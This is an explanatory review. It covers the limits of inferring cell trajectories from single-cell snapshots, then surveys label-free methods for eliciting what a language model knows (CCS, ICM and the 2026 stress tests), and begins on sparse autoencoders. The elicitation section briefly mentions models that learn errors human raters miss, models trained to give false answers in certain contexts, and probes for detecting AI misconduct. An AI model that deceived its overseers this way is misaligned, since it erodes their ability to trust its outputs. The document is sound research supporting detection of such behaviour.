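Better simulators would not remove another difficulty, which concerns the real data. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, show that even a perfect snapshot is compatible with many different processes. They start from a rule of bookkeeping. In any small region of gene-activity space, the number of cells changes only because cells move in or out, or because they appear or disappear there:

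∂*c*/∂*t* = −∇·(*cv*) + *Rc*.

Here *c* is the density of cells in the region and *v* is their average velocity. *R* is the net rate at which cells appear through division or migration and disappear through death or departure. A snapshot gives an estimate of *c*, but the researcher wants *v*.

One obstacle is that *R* is unknown. Suppose the cells form a line between states A and B. If new cells enter at A and old ones leave at B, the flow runs from A to B, but if they enter at B and leave at A, the same line of cells flows the other way. Another obstacle is that *v* is only an average. A net flow of ten cells a day could mean that ten move forward and none move back, or that 110 move forward and 100 move back. These two cases lead to very different predictions about a single cell's next move.

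Rotation is even harder to detect. Take a round cloud of cells with density *c* proportional to exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2), and let every cell circle the centre with velocity *u* = (−*y*, *x*). The density varies only along the radius and the cells move at right angles to it, so ∇·(*cu*) = 0 and the cloud never changes. A snapshot of circling cells is therefore identical to one of cells at rest. A snapshot also does not reveal lasting properties that sequencing did not measure, such as a cell's location in the tissue or how its DNA is packed. Two cells with the same gene activity could differ in such a property and have different futures.

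Weinreb and colleagues then list assumptions that are enough for a unique answer. Measured gene activity must contain everything relevant to a cell's future, apart from chance. There must be no rotation, so that cells drift downhill on a landscape *F*, like balls on a slope. They also treat the random part of the movement as equally strong everywhere, with strength *D*. The rule then becomes

∂*c*/∂*t* = ½*D*∇²*c* + ∇·(*c*∇*F*) + *Rc*,

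and *F* follows from the snapshot once the researcher supplies *D*, *R* and the rate at which the population is changing. The need for outside information is clearest when the population is steady and no cells enter or leave. The solution is then *F* = −(*D*/2) log *c*, plus a constant. If *D* is doubled, the landscape becomes twice as steep and everything happens twice as fast, but the snapshot stays the same.

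The team built these assumptions into a method called population balance analysis and tested what happens when they fail. With 200 simulated cells that obeyed the assumptions, and correct values for *D* and *R*, its predictions of timing and of each cell's eventual fate correlated with the truth at above 0.96. When *D* and *R* were wrong by a factor of five, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for timing but could fall to about 0.77 for fate. In another simulation, cells oscillated before committing to one of two fates. The method could not identify which fate the oscillating cells favoured, and it underestimated how long they oscillated. On 3,803 real blood progenitors, predicted fates correlated at 0.91 with earlier laboratory measurements, after the team excluded one cell population for which the prediction matched newer experiments but not an older one. The assumptions can evidently be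 good enough for a well-studied tissue, though for blood the team could estimate *R* from decades of earlier research.

They suggest that "manifold discovery" might be a more accurate name for what the most useful current methods do. These methods can reliably find a curve or tree through the cells, but give little indication of which process produced it.

Later mathematical work has made these limits more precise. *Gradient-flow SDEs have unique transient population dynamics* (2025) shows that if cells do move on a landscape, several snapshots of a changing population can determine both the landscape and the strength of the noise, so researchers no longer need to know *D* in advance. Rotation remains a problem. *Beyond Gradient Flow* (2026) analyses two families of methods that connect successive snapshots by efficient paths. One family returns a pure landscape flow, at least under the conditions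 of the proof, and the other only adds a landscape correction to whatever motion the user assumed at the start. So if neither finds a cycle, that is not evidence that the cells do not cycle.

Developers sometimes test how much a new tool depends on an input by leaving it out. *scPD*, a 2026 program, can run without measurements of population size, and its results were highly consistent with those of the full model. This suggests that the missing measurements matter little, but both modes rely on the same model of how cells move, so an error in that model could affect both. Experiments that disable particular genes offer more independent evidence. *Simulation-free Structure Learning for Stochastic Population Dynamics* (2025) describes how researchers can compare the development of altered and unaltered populations. This comparison can help because two processes that produce the same snapshot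 in unaltered cells may respond differently when a gene is disabled.

### Following families of cells

Unmeasured properties are a particular problem because the analysis does not reveal that they are missing. Prokop and Gelens (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology*, note that methods that fit equations to data by regression cannot show on their own whether the data include every relevant variable. To find out whether gene activity is enough to predict a cell's future, researchers need some record of what cells became.

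Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, obtained such a record for mouse blood progenitors. They inserted a random DNA sequence, or barcode, into each cell, and its descendants inherited it. The cells copied the barcode into RNA, so one round of sequencing revealed both a cell's gene activity and its family. After the cells had divided, the team sequenced some members of each family and let the others continue to develop. The cells sequenced early showed the starting state, and their relatives later showed which fates it could lead to. Because sequencing destroys each cell, the method relies on sister cells being similar soon after division.

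The results partly supported trajectory inference, because cells progressed steadily through pseudotime, but their fates were harder to predict. Sister cells that developed apart tended to reach similar fates, which their gene activity did not fully explain, so they must have inherited some bias that RNA sequencing missed. Cells also committed to a fate earlier than the leading computational methods could detect. A method could therefore put every cell in the right order and still be wrong about when the paths diverge. Simulated cells would not have exposed this problem unless someone had built a hidden, heritable bias into the simulator.

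Li, Bowling and colleagues (2023), in *A mouse model with high clonal barcode diversity*, found a candidate for what had been missing. In their mice, related cells resembled one another strongly in DNA methylation, a chemical marking that cells can pass on when they divide, and much less in RNA. This makes methylation a plausible carrier of the bias but does not show that it controls fate. Lineage tracing has also grown in scale. In October 2026, *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* reported family trees for more than 1.4 million cells from 16 mouse embryos, resolving about 75% of the cell divisions. Unlike most of the silver standards in the 2019 benchmark, references of this kind are independent of similarity in gene activity.

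### RNA velocity

RNA velocity seemed to offer a way to get direction from a snapshot without barcodes. A cell first makes an unfinished form of each RNA molecule and then processes it into the mature form. If *u* is the amount of unfinished RNA for a gene and *s* the amount of mature RNA, a simple model gives

d*s*/d*t* = β*u* − γ*s*,

where β is the rate of processing and γ the rate of decay. A large stock of unfinished RNA suggests that the gene's activity is rising. Software combines these estimates across genes and draws them as arrows on a two-dimensional map of the cells. The arrows often flow smoothly from immature to mature cells, which looks convincing, especially to somebody who already expects that direction.

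According to Cannoodt and colleagues, nobody had measured the accuracy of these methods before 2021, mainly because real data do not include the true velocities. dyngen records them, so the team ran the two available programs, velocyto and scVelo, on 42 simulated datasets. The arrows were fairly accurate. On a scale where 1 means the right direction and 0 means a right angle to it, three quarters of the scores were above 0.606. For individual genes, however, three quarters of the correlations between estimated and true velocity were below 0.156. An arrow averages over many genes and neighbouring cells, so it can point the right way even if most of the estimates behind it are poor. Biologists therefore have much less reason to trust the same output when they use it to decide which genes are switching on.

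The simulation also made the test easier in some respects. Like the simple equation, dyngen gives each molecule a constant chance of being processed or breaking down. *Studying stochastic systems biology of the cell with single-cell genomics data* objects that RNA velocity programs use simple models of noise, whereas living cells make RNA in bursts. dyngen calculates the rate of RNA production from the average activity of a gene's switch, so it probably understates these bursts and tests the objection only weakly. Newer methods are still tested on dyngen data. *GraphVelo allows for accurate inference of multimodal velocities and molecular mechanisms* (2025) included three dyngen datasets among its tests, each with 1,000 cells and 100 genes.

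### Ordering cells and testing genes on the same data

After ordering the cells, biologists usually look for genes whose activity changes along the order. A standard statistical test assumes that the order was obtained independently of the gene counts, such as from a clock. Pseudotime, the inferred order, is computed from the same counts that are being tested, so some genes will appear to follow the order only because they helped to create it.

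The size of this effect can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that 400 cells are all at the same stage, so there is no process to find, and that the activity of 100 genes is independent noise with variance 1. The first principal component is then the direction in which the noise happens to vary most, and its variance is about (1 + √(100/400))² = 2.25, compared with 1 for a direction chosen in advance. The squared correlations of the 100 genes with this component also add up to 2.25, an average of 0.0225 per gene. For an order unrelated to the genes, the average would be about 1/400, or 0.0025. The correlations are therefore typically three times as large as for an unrelated order, and a test that should flag 5% of the genes flags about half of them. More data make this worse, and with 10,000 cells the correlations are 11 times as large and the test flags about 86% of the genes.

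Researchers can expose the problem with a null control, in which they run the whole analysis on cells with no process to find and count the discoveries. Simulators are well suited to this because most of those that Crowell and colleagues tested can imitate a single uniform group of cells without the user adding anything arbitrary.

Permutation, or shuffling, can also work, but only if it includes the ordering step. If researchers shuffle the finished pseudotimes among the cells, they break the link that the ordering created, which makes the original correlations look strong by comparison. Shuffling each gene's counts separately across the cells and then ordering the shuffled cells from scratch avoids this problem. In the example above, the shuffled data would then produce correlations as inflated as the original ones, and the false positive rate would return to about 5%.

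Count splitting addresses the problem by dividing each cell's RNA molecules between two tables, with a coin toss for each molecule. Both tables contain every cell, so the researcher can order the cells with the first and run the test on the second. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the noise in the two tables is independent, and the test has its intended 5% error rate. The order is noisier, however, because it uses only half of the molecules. Splitting the cells instead would not solve the problem, because the cells used for testing would still need pseudotimes, which have to come from their own gene counts.

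Real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and when they do, the two tables are not independent. For example, Splatter's simplest model gives a gene with an average count of 5 a variance of 5 + 0.1 × 5² = 7.5. After an even split, each half has variance 3.125 and the two halves have covariance 0.625, so their correlation is 0.2. If this extra variation is only noise, the false positive rate in the example becomes about 9% with 400 cells and about 40% with 10,000. A modified split can restore independence, but it requires a good estimate of each gene's extra variation. Even a perfect split cannot identify which process produced the order of the cells. If the cells differ mainly in how far they are through cell division, the genes involved in division will pass the test, whether or not the cells are developing into anything.

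## Looking for what a model knows with contrast pairs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values, just as trajectory inference relies on the similarity between cells. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced CCS for cases where a model's answers may be less reliable than its activations. A model trained to imitate human writing also learns common misconceptions, and training it to please human raters can teach it errors that the raters do not notice. Such a model might still represent the truth internally, because the truth helps predict many kinds of text.

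### From contrast pairs to a probe

The method starts with a list of yes/no questions. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other is false, but neither is labeled. The researcher runs both versions through the model and saves the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. After this normalisation the two groups have the same centre, and ideally the main remaining difference within a pair is that one version is true.

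A linear probe then converts each normalised activation *h* into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *θ* is a direction in activation space and *b* is an offset, and training has to find both. Let *p*⁺ be the output for the "Yes" version of a question and *p*⁻ the output for the "No" version. The two probabilities should add up to 1, so the first part of the loss penalises any departure from this:

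consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

A probe could satisfy this condition by returning 0.5 for every text. The second part of the loss penalises such indecision:

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Two outputs of 0.5 have a confidence loss of 0.25. The confidence loss also has a useless solution, returning 0 for every text, but that solution has a consistency loss of 1. Training therefore minimises the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the questions. To answer a new question, the researcher averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and treats a result above 0.5 as a "yes".

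### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, all small by current standards, and ten datasets that included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, balanced so that each answer was correct equally often. They ran the search from ten random starts and kept the probe with the lowest loss. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.8% for asking the models directly, or 67.2% after correcting for any bias towards one of the answers. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

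A CCS probe fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so its direction was not specific to product reviews. This result is weaker evidence that the direction represents truth, since a direction that tracked whether the last word fits the preceding text would presumably transfer too.

In a test closer to the intended use, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With this prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models answered about as well as before. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd answers may have confused UnifiedQA without making it imitate them. The team did not test models that actively deceive because they knew of no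 suitable setup. Researchers have since trained models to give false answers in known contexts.

A simpler method did almost as well as CCS, with an average accuracy of 70.1%. It subtracts one normalised activation in each pair from the other and finds the first principal component of these differences. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning it stands out strongly in the activations. The result would also be expected if both methods find whatever is most salient, and that happened to be truth on these datasets. The Component 1 baseline in the trajectory benchmark did well for a similar reason.

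### Settling the sign with labels

Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.1 for "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is [0.9 − (1 − 0.1)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is 0.1² = 0.01, so the total loss is 0.01. Now suppose another probe returns 0.1 and 0.9. Its consistency loss is [0.1 − (1 − 0.9)]² = 0 and its confidence loss is again 0.01, so its total loss is the same even though its outputs imply that cats are not mammals.

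This ambiguity affects the whole probe. Reversing the signs of *θ* and *b* turns every 0.9 into 0.1 and every 0.1 into 0.9, so a good probe has a counterpart that gives the opposite answer to every question. Burns and colleagues chose between the two by scoring both against the test questions' labels and reporting the higher accuracy.

Choosing the sign takes only one bit of information and inflates the scores very little. On 400 test questions, a probe that guesses at random would average about 52% under this rule instead of 50%. The missing bit matters much more in real use, because the wrong sign would turn an accuracy of 71% into 29%.

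Burns and colleagues also describe a way to find the sign without labels, in principle. If a probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, exactly one of them should be true. The statement "A and B" must then be false, and whichever side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the direction tracks truth and the model represents the truth of compound statements along the same direction.

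### Any yes/no property can reach a perfect loss

The loss also cannot distinguish the two sides of a single question. This is a more serious problem because it allows any yes/no property of the questions, however irrelevant, to reach the best possible CCS loss, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

The proof uses an arbitrary property, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, and a probe that returns *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for questions without it. For questions with the property, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min(1, 0)² = 0. For questions without it, they are [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and min(0, 1)² = 0. The total loss is therefore zero, and no probe can do better because both losses are squares, which cannot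 be negative. Yet this probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to all the others.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both of the probe's outputs on each question with 1 minus their values reverses its answers to those questions. The loss does not change, provided that the confidence loss treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original version did not. So for every possible list of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

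The theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text, but CCS normally fits a linear probe to a model's activations. The model may not represent the number of letters. Even if it does, a direction for that property alone would give the same output for both versions of a question, and the consistency loss would be high. To get a low loss, the probe needs a direction that combines the property with the final "Yes" or "No". Inductive bias could therefore still favour truth. Inductive bias means everything apart from the loss that makes one solution more likely than another, such as the probe's linear form, the training procedure and the wording of the prompts. Farquhar and colleagues saw no principled reason to expect this bias to favour truth, and they designed experiments to find out what happens in practice.

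### Random words and Alice's opinions

The experiments used T5-11B, from the original study; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters. The team compared CCS with principal component analysis and k-means, a standard clustering method. They used a probe with random weights as a null control and a probe trained with labels to show what was achievable. They ran each method from 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

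In the first experiment, the team added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods scored about 50% at classifying the reviews as positive or negative, though they had done well on the same reviews without the added words. Principal component analysis and k-means separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. CCS gave mixed results, and a substantial number of its runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

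This can happen even though both versions of a question end with the same extra word. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain that it can occur if the model also represents combinations of features. For example, suppose that along some direction the activation for "positive" exceeds the one for "negative" by 5 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 3 when it ends in "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 4, leaving +1 for every "Banana" question and −1 for every "Shed" question. A probe along this direction can have a low loss, and it will answer "positive" whenever the prompt ends in "Banana".

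The second experiment replaced the random words with a distraction more like those in real datasets. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose opinions everybody copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. On Chinchilla, the methods predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment poorly. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the prompt had to repeat it several times before the effect was as clear in T5-FLAN-XXL.

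The experiment shows that the methods missed the sentiment of the review, but it doesn't identify what they found instead. The probes may have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a much simpler feature would give the same result. Alice's opinion and the end of the prompt each contain the word "positive" or "negative", and the probes may only be detecting whether the two words match.

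The third experiment removed this repetition by leaving Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she deliberately got wrong. The team chose the sign of each probe using only the other topics, so a probe that followed Alice would be wrong about companies. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS runs followed her. Principal component analysis and k-means remained accurate, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on three other models and obtained high accuracy throughout. The distractions they tested also generally had weaker effects, so how easily a probe goes wrong depends a great deal on the model.

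A researcher could introduce the remaining distraction by accident, through the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues asked about common misconceptions with a plain prompt, a prompt that added instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and a prompt that attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. Accuracy on Chinchilla was higher with the instructions, with or without the professor. However, the instructions may have made the model evaluate the statements more carefully, which would also change accuracy. A similar experiment by Laurito and colleagues on Mistral-7B helps to separate these explanations. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three prompts, while principal component analysis rose from 66% with the plain prompt to 79% with the others. Since the labeled probe did equally well with every prompt, the instructions had mainly changed how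 much the relevant information stood out.

### Why salient features win

CCS and principal component analysis also tended to give the same answers. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the expected agreement for each model and dataset, and the actual agreement was always higher. This is surprising at first, because principal component analysis does not use the rule that probabilities must add up to 1.

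Laurito and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Let *a* and *c* be the positions of the two versions of a question along some direction. Normalisation makes the average of each zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(*a* − *c*) = E[*a*²] + E[*c*²] − 2E[*ac*],

where E is the average over questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes the probe's outputs confident. The last term adds to the total when *a* and *c* have opposite signs, which makes the outputs consistent. A direction with a high variance will therefore tend to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

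Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama 2, using five datasets on which the full method worked well. Without the consistency loss, accuracy changed by at most 6 percentage points. Without the confidence loss, it fell from 87–100% to 60–70%. The consistency loss, which encodes the logic of negation, was evidently the less important part, at least once the contrast pairs were in place. The confidence loss was meant to rule out the solution that returns 0.5 for everything, but accuracy stayed low without it even when the researchers ruled out that solution in other ways. They found that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.

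### Repairs to the method

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to remove distractions before fitting the probe. They average the two activations in each contrast pair and sort the averages into clusters of similar questions. They then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. In the earlier example, this would subtract 5 from the "Banana" differences and 3 from the "Shed" differences, leaving nothing for the probe to find along that direction.

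The table shows their results for film reviews on Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 fits.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

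The gains with random words are large, but cluster normalisation made almost no difference to the effect of the three prompts about literal answers. The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the answer. That assumption could easily be false for film reviews, where both versions of a question contain the same review. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, "positive" would be correct throughout one cluster and wrong throughout the other, and normalisation would remove the variable the researcher wanted.

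In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem instead looked for the direction along which the variance of the differences most exceeds the variance of the activations. The first two terms of the equation above then cancel, so the quantity to maximise is −2E[*ac*]. The search becomes an eigenvalue problem, which standard linear algebra solves exactly, without a random start. Across nine datasets, the method's accuracy matched that of CCS wherever CCS was reliable. On the other datasets, it fell between the best and worst CCS runs.

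The solution also includes a ranked list of other directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly it separates the pairs. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two stood out. The researchers read the examples at the extremes of the first COPA direction and found that it separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, such as "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". This direction's accuracy on the intended question was 53%, close to guessing. The second direction reached 70%, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

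This diagnostic is useful because it can show that a dataset contains more than one candidate, but choosing between them still took human judgement and labels. A single large eigenvalue would not prove that the candidate represents truth, since a strong enough distraction could also produce one. The sign also remains ambiguous, because exchanging the two versions of a question leaves the product *ac* unchanged.

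### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced it in June 2025. The idea is that correct labels should make sense together, so a model that sees most of them as examples should be able to predict the rest. For a set of labels *D*, the method calculates

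*U*(*D*) = *α* × *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

To calculate *P*, the method hides each label in turn, finds the log probability that the model gives it when all the other labelled examples are in the prompt, and adds up the results. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that both have the label "True". The number *α* sets the balance between *P* and *I*. Without *I*, the search can give every example the same label, which makes the labels easy to predict but useless.

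Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It resolves any contradictions a change creates and keeps the change if *U* rises. To help it escape poor early choices, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers *U*, but less often as the search continues. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. The method needs no outside labels to determine the sign, because the model predicts the words "True" and "False". Accuracy fell only moderately even when all eight starting labels were wrong.

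The table gives the accuracy of the resulting Llama 3 models on new examples. For GSM8K, the models here judge solutions to school maths problems. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and for Alpaca the models judge which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
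| Alpaca | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels were correct benchmark answers for the first two tasks. For Alpaca, they came from a single human annotator per example, which may be why the label-free method did better there. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of how close the results came to training on real labels, so they removed the labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of the researchers also replicated the findings with separate code and another model. The comparison with CCS is less even, since ICM retrains the model and CCS only fits a linear probe to it. However, the CCS figures use the best layer and the better sign.

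The team also tried a task that people do poorly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM and training on the correct labels both reached about 80%. In a larger experiment, the researchers used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another of Anthropic's models rated this assistant's responses about as highly, on average, as those of an assistant trained with human labels. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. An earlier summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, reported that an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed its human-supervised counterpart.

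These results show that a label-free method can work very well when the model already has a strong concept of what the researcher wants. To test the method when the model lacks such a concept, Wen and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way of knowing this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. It still returned a full set of labels, presumably based on some other idea of what makes a good poem. Because these labels were coherent, a user without the correct ones could have thought the method had worked.

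### Stress tests in 2026

The benchmarks behind these successes may have been unusually favourable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued that such datasets often have three convenient properties: truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can determine the answer to every question. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models.

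The methods included CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapped prompting. Bootstrapped prompting is similar to ICM but takes less compute, and it uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next. The team also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe with labels on an easy task in the hope that it will also work on harder ones. The easy task here was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The team again compared the results with those of probes with random weights and probes trained on the correct labels. For methods that left the sign ambiguous, the team used labels to choose the better sign.

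To test salience, they asked which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct and added a feature to one solution at random. When the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model, which users of a label-free method can't check directly.

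Naturally occurring features can be just as distracting. One dataset contained statements by politicians that varied in whether they were factually correct and whether they were left-wing. All the methods worked when the prompt asked about political leaning. When it asked about factual correctness, the answers of every method except ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better than correctness. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for explicitness, or better. Of these datasets, the team tried cluster normalisation only on the maths problems with the professor's opinion, where it did not appreciably help CCS or principal component analysis.

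The second set of tests used unbalanced training data, because someone looking for rare misconduct by an AI system would probably have many harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Normalisation should work badly on such data. If every claim is correct, the version ending in "True" is always the true one, so subtracting the average for "True" removes the information about truth along with the information about the word. CCS and principal component analysis did get much worse when all the maths solutions in the training data were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data, even though the same argument applies. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

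They then tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded 0.75. The label-free methods had done poorly even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as text length.

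The third set of tests mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. The team calculated what share of the total variation in scores came from variation within the maths. If the correct solutions all scored 1, the incorrect ones 0 and the opinions 0.5, the result would be 100%. If the scores for maths and politics had the same distribution, it would be 50%. Every method without labels for the target task stayed below 60%, even though some separated correct from incorrect maths quite well, with ranking scores above 0.8. Some of the probes had mostly learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

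The team acknowledges that the mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and it probably made it easier for a probe to separate the two sources. The overconfidence of bootstrapped prompting is harder to dismiss. Its scores separated correct from incorrect maths well, so a researcher who checked it only on questions with known answers would have had little reason to doubt its scores on the others.

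### Partial help from ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the methods. One was to combine many probes, hoping that some would track truth even if the most salient one did not. They used 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, and weighted each by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy task. The ensembles of principal components were not distracted by political leaning in the politicians' statements, but they failed on the online comments. Many probes can share one error, so agreement within an ensemble has the same weakness as agreement between trajectory methods.

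The other was to use labels from an easy task, either to choose among probes or as part of the training loss. Easy labels can determine the sign and rule out some distractions, since a direction for political leaning should be of little use for comparing numbers. A probe trained only on the easy task also avoids the problem of unbalanced data, because it never trains on the target dataset. On the command sequences, this probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

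That score may partly reflect a quirk of the data. In 58% of the safe sequences, at least one command came from a weaker model, but none did in the malicious sequences, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by recognising the weaker model's style. The same approach reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. CCS had reached 0.75 with that model on balanced data, so its activations did contain more of the relevant information. The researchers could see the difference between 0.87 and 0.67 only because they had labels for the command sequences themselves.

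## Sparse autoencoders tested on simulated activations

A few hundred labelled questions are enough to check contrast-consistent search, because it looks for only one variable. A sparse autoencoder is harder to check, because it returns thousands of latents and nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. Researchers have therefore built artificial activations from features they chose, and checked how many of those features a sparse autoencoder finds.

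### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes the latent strengths *z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*) from an activation *h*, and its decoder computes the reconstruction *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*. In the standard version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …),

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, puts a price λ on latent strength, so most latents stay at zero. The columns of *D*, which are the latents' directions, have length 1. Otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

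The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it also shrinks strengths that ought to be large. Most of the newer variants enforce sparsity in some other way:

- TopK keeps the *k* strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the *kB* strongest latents across a batch of *B* activations, so some activations can have more than others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes.
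- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, removes strengths below it and leaves those above it unchanged.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, such as the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on, and each has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general features.
- Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left.

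### Reconstruction, direction and timing

Three scores recur in these tests. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Var(*h*),

where E is the average over activations and Var(*h*) is their total variance. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and returning the average activation every time scores 0. This is the only one of the three that researchers can calculate for a real model, because it does not require the true features.

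The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the directions of latents with those of the true features. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An algorithm pairs latents with true features, one to one, to maximize the sum of the cosines' absolute values. The MCC is the average absolute cosine of the pairs.

F1 measures how well each latent detects when the true feature closest to it in direction occurs. The latent's precision *P* is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall *R* is the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Its F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and the overall score is the average over the latents.

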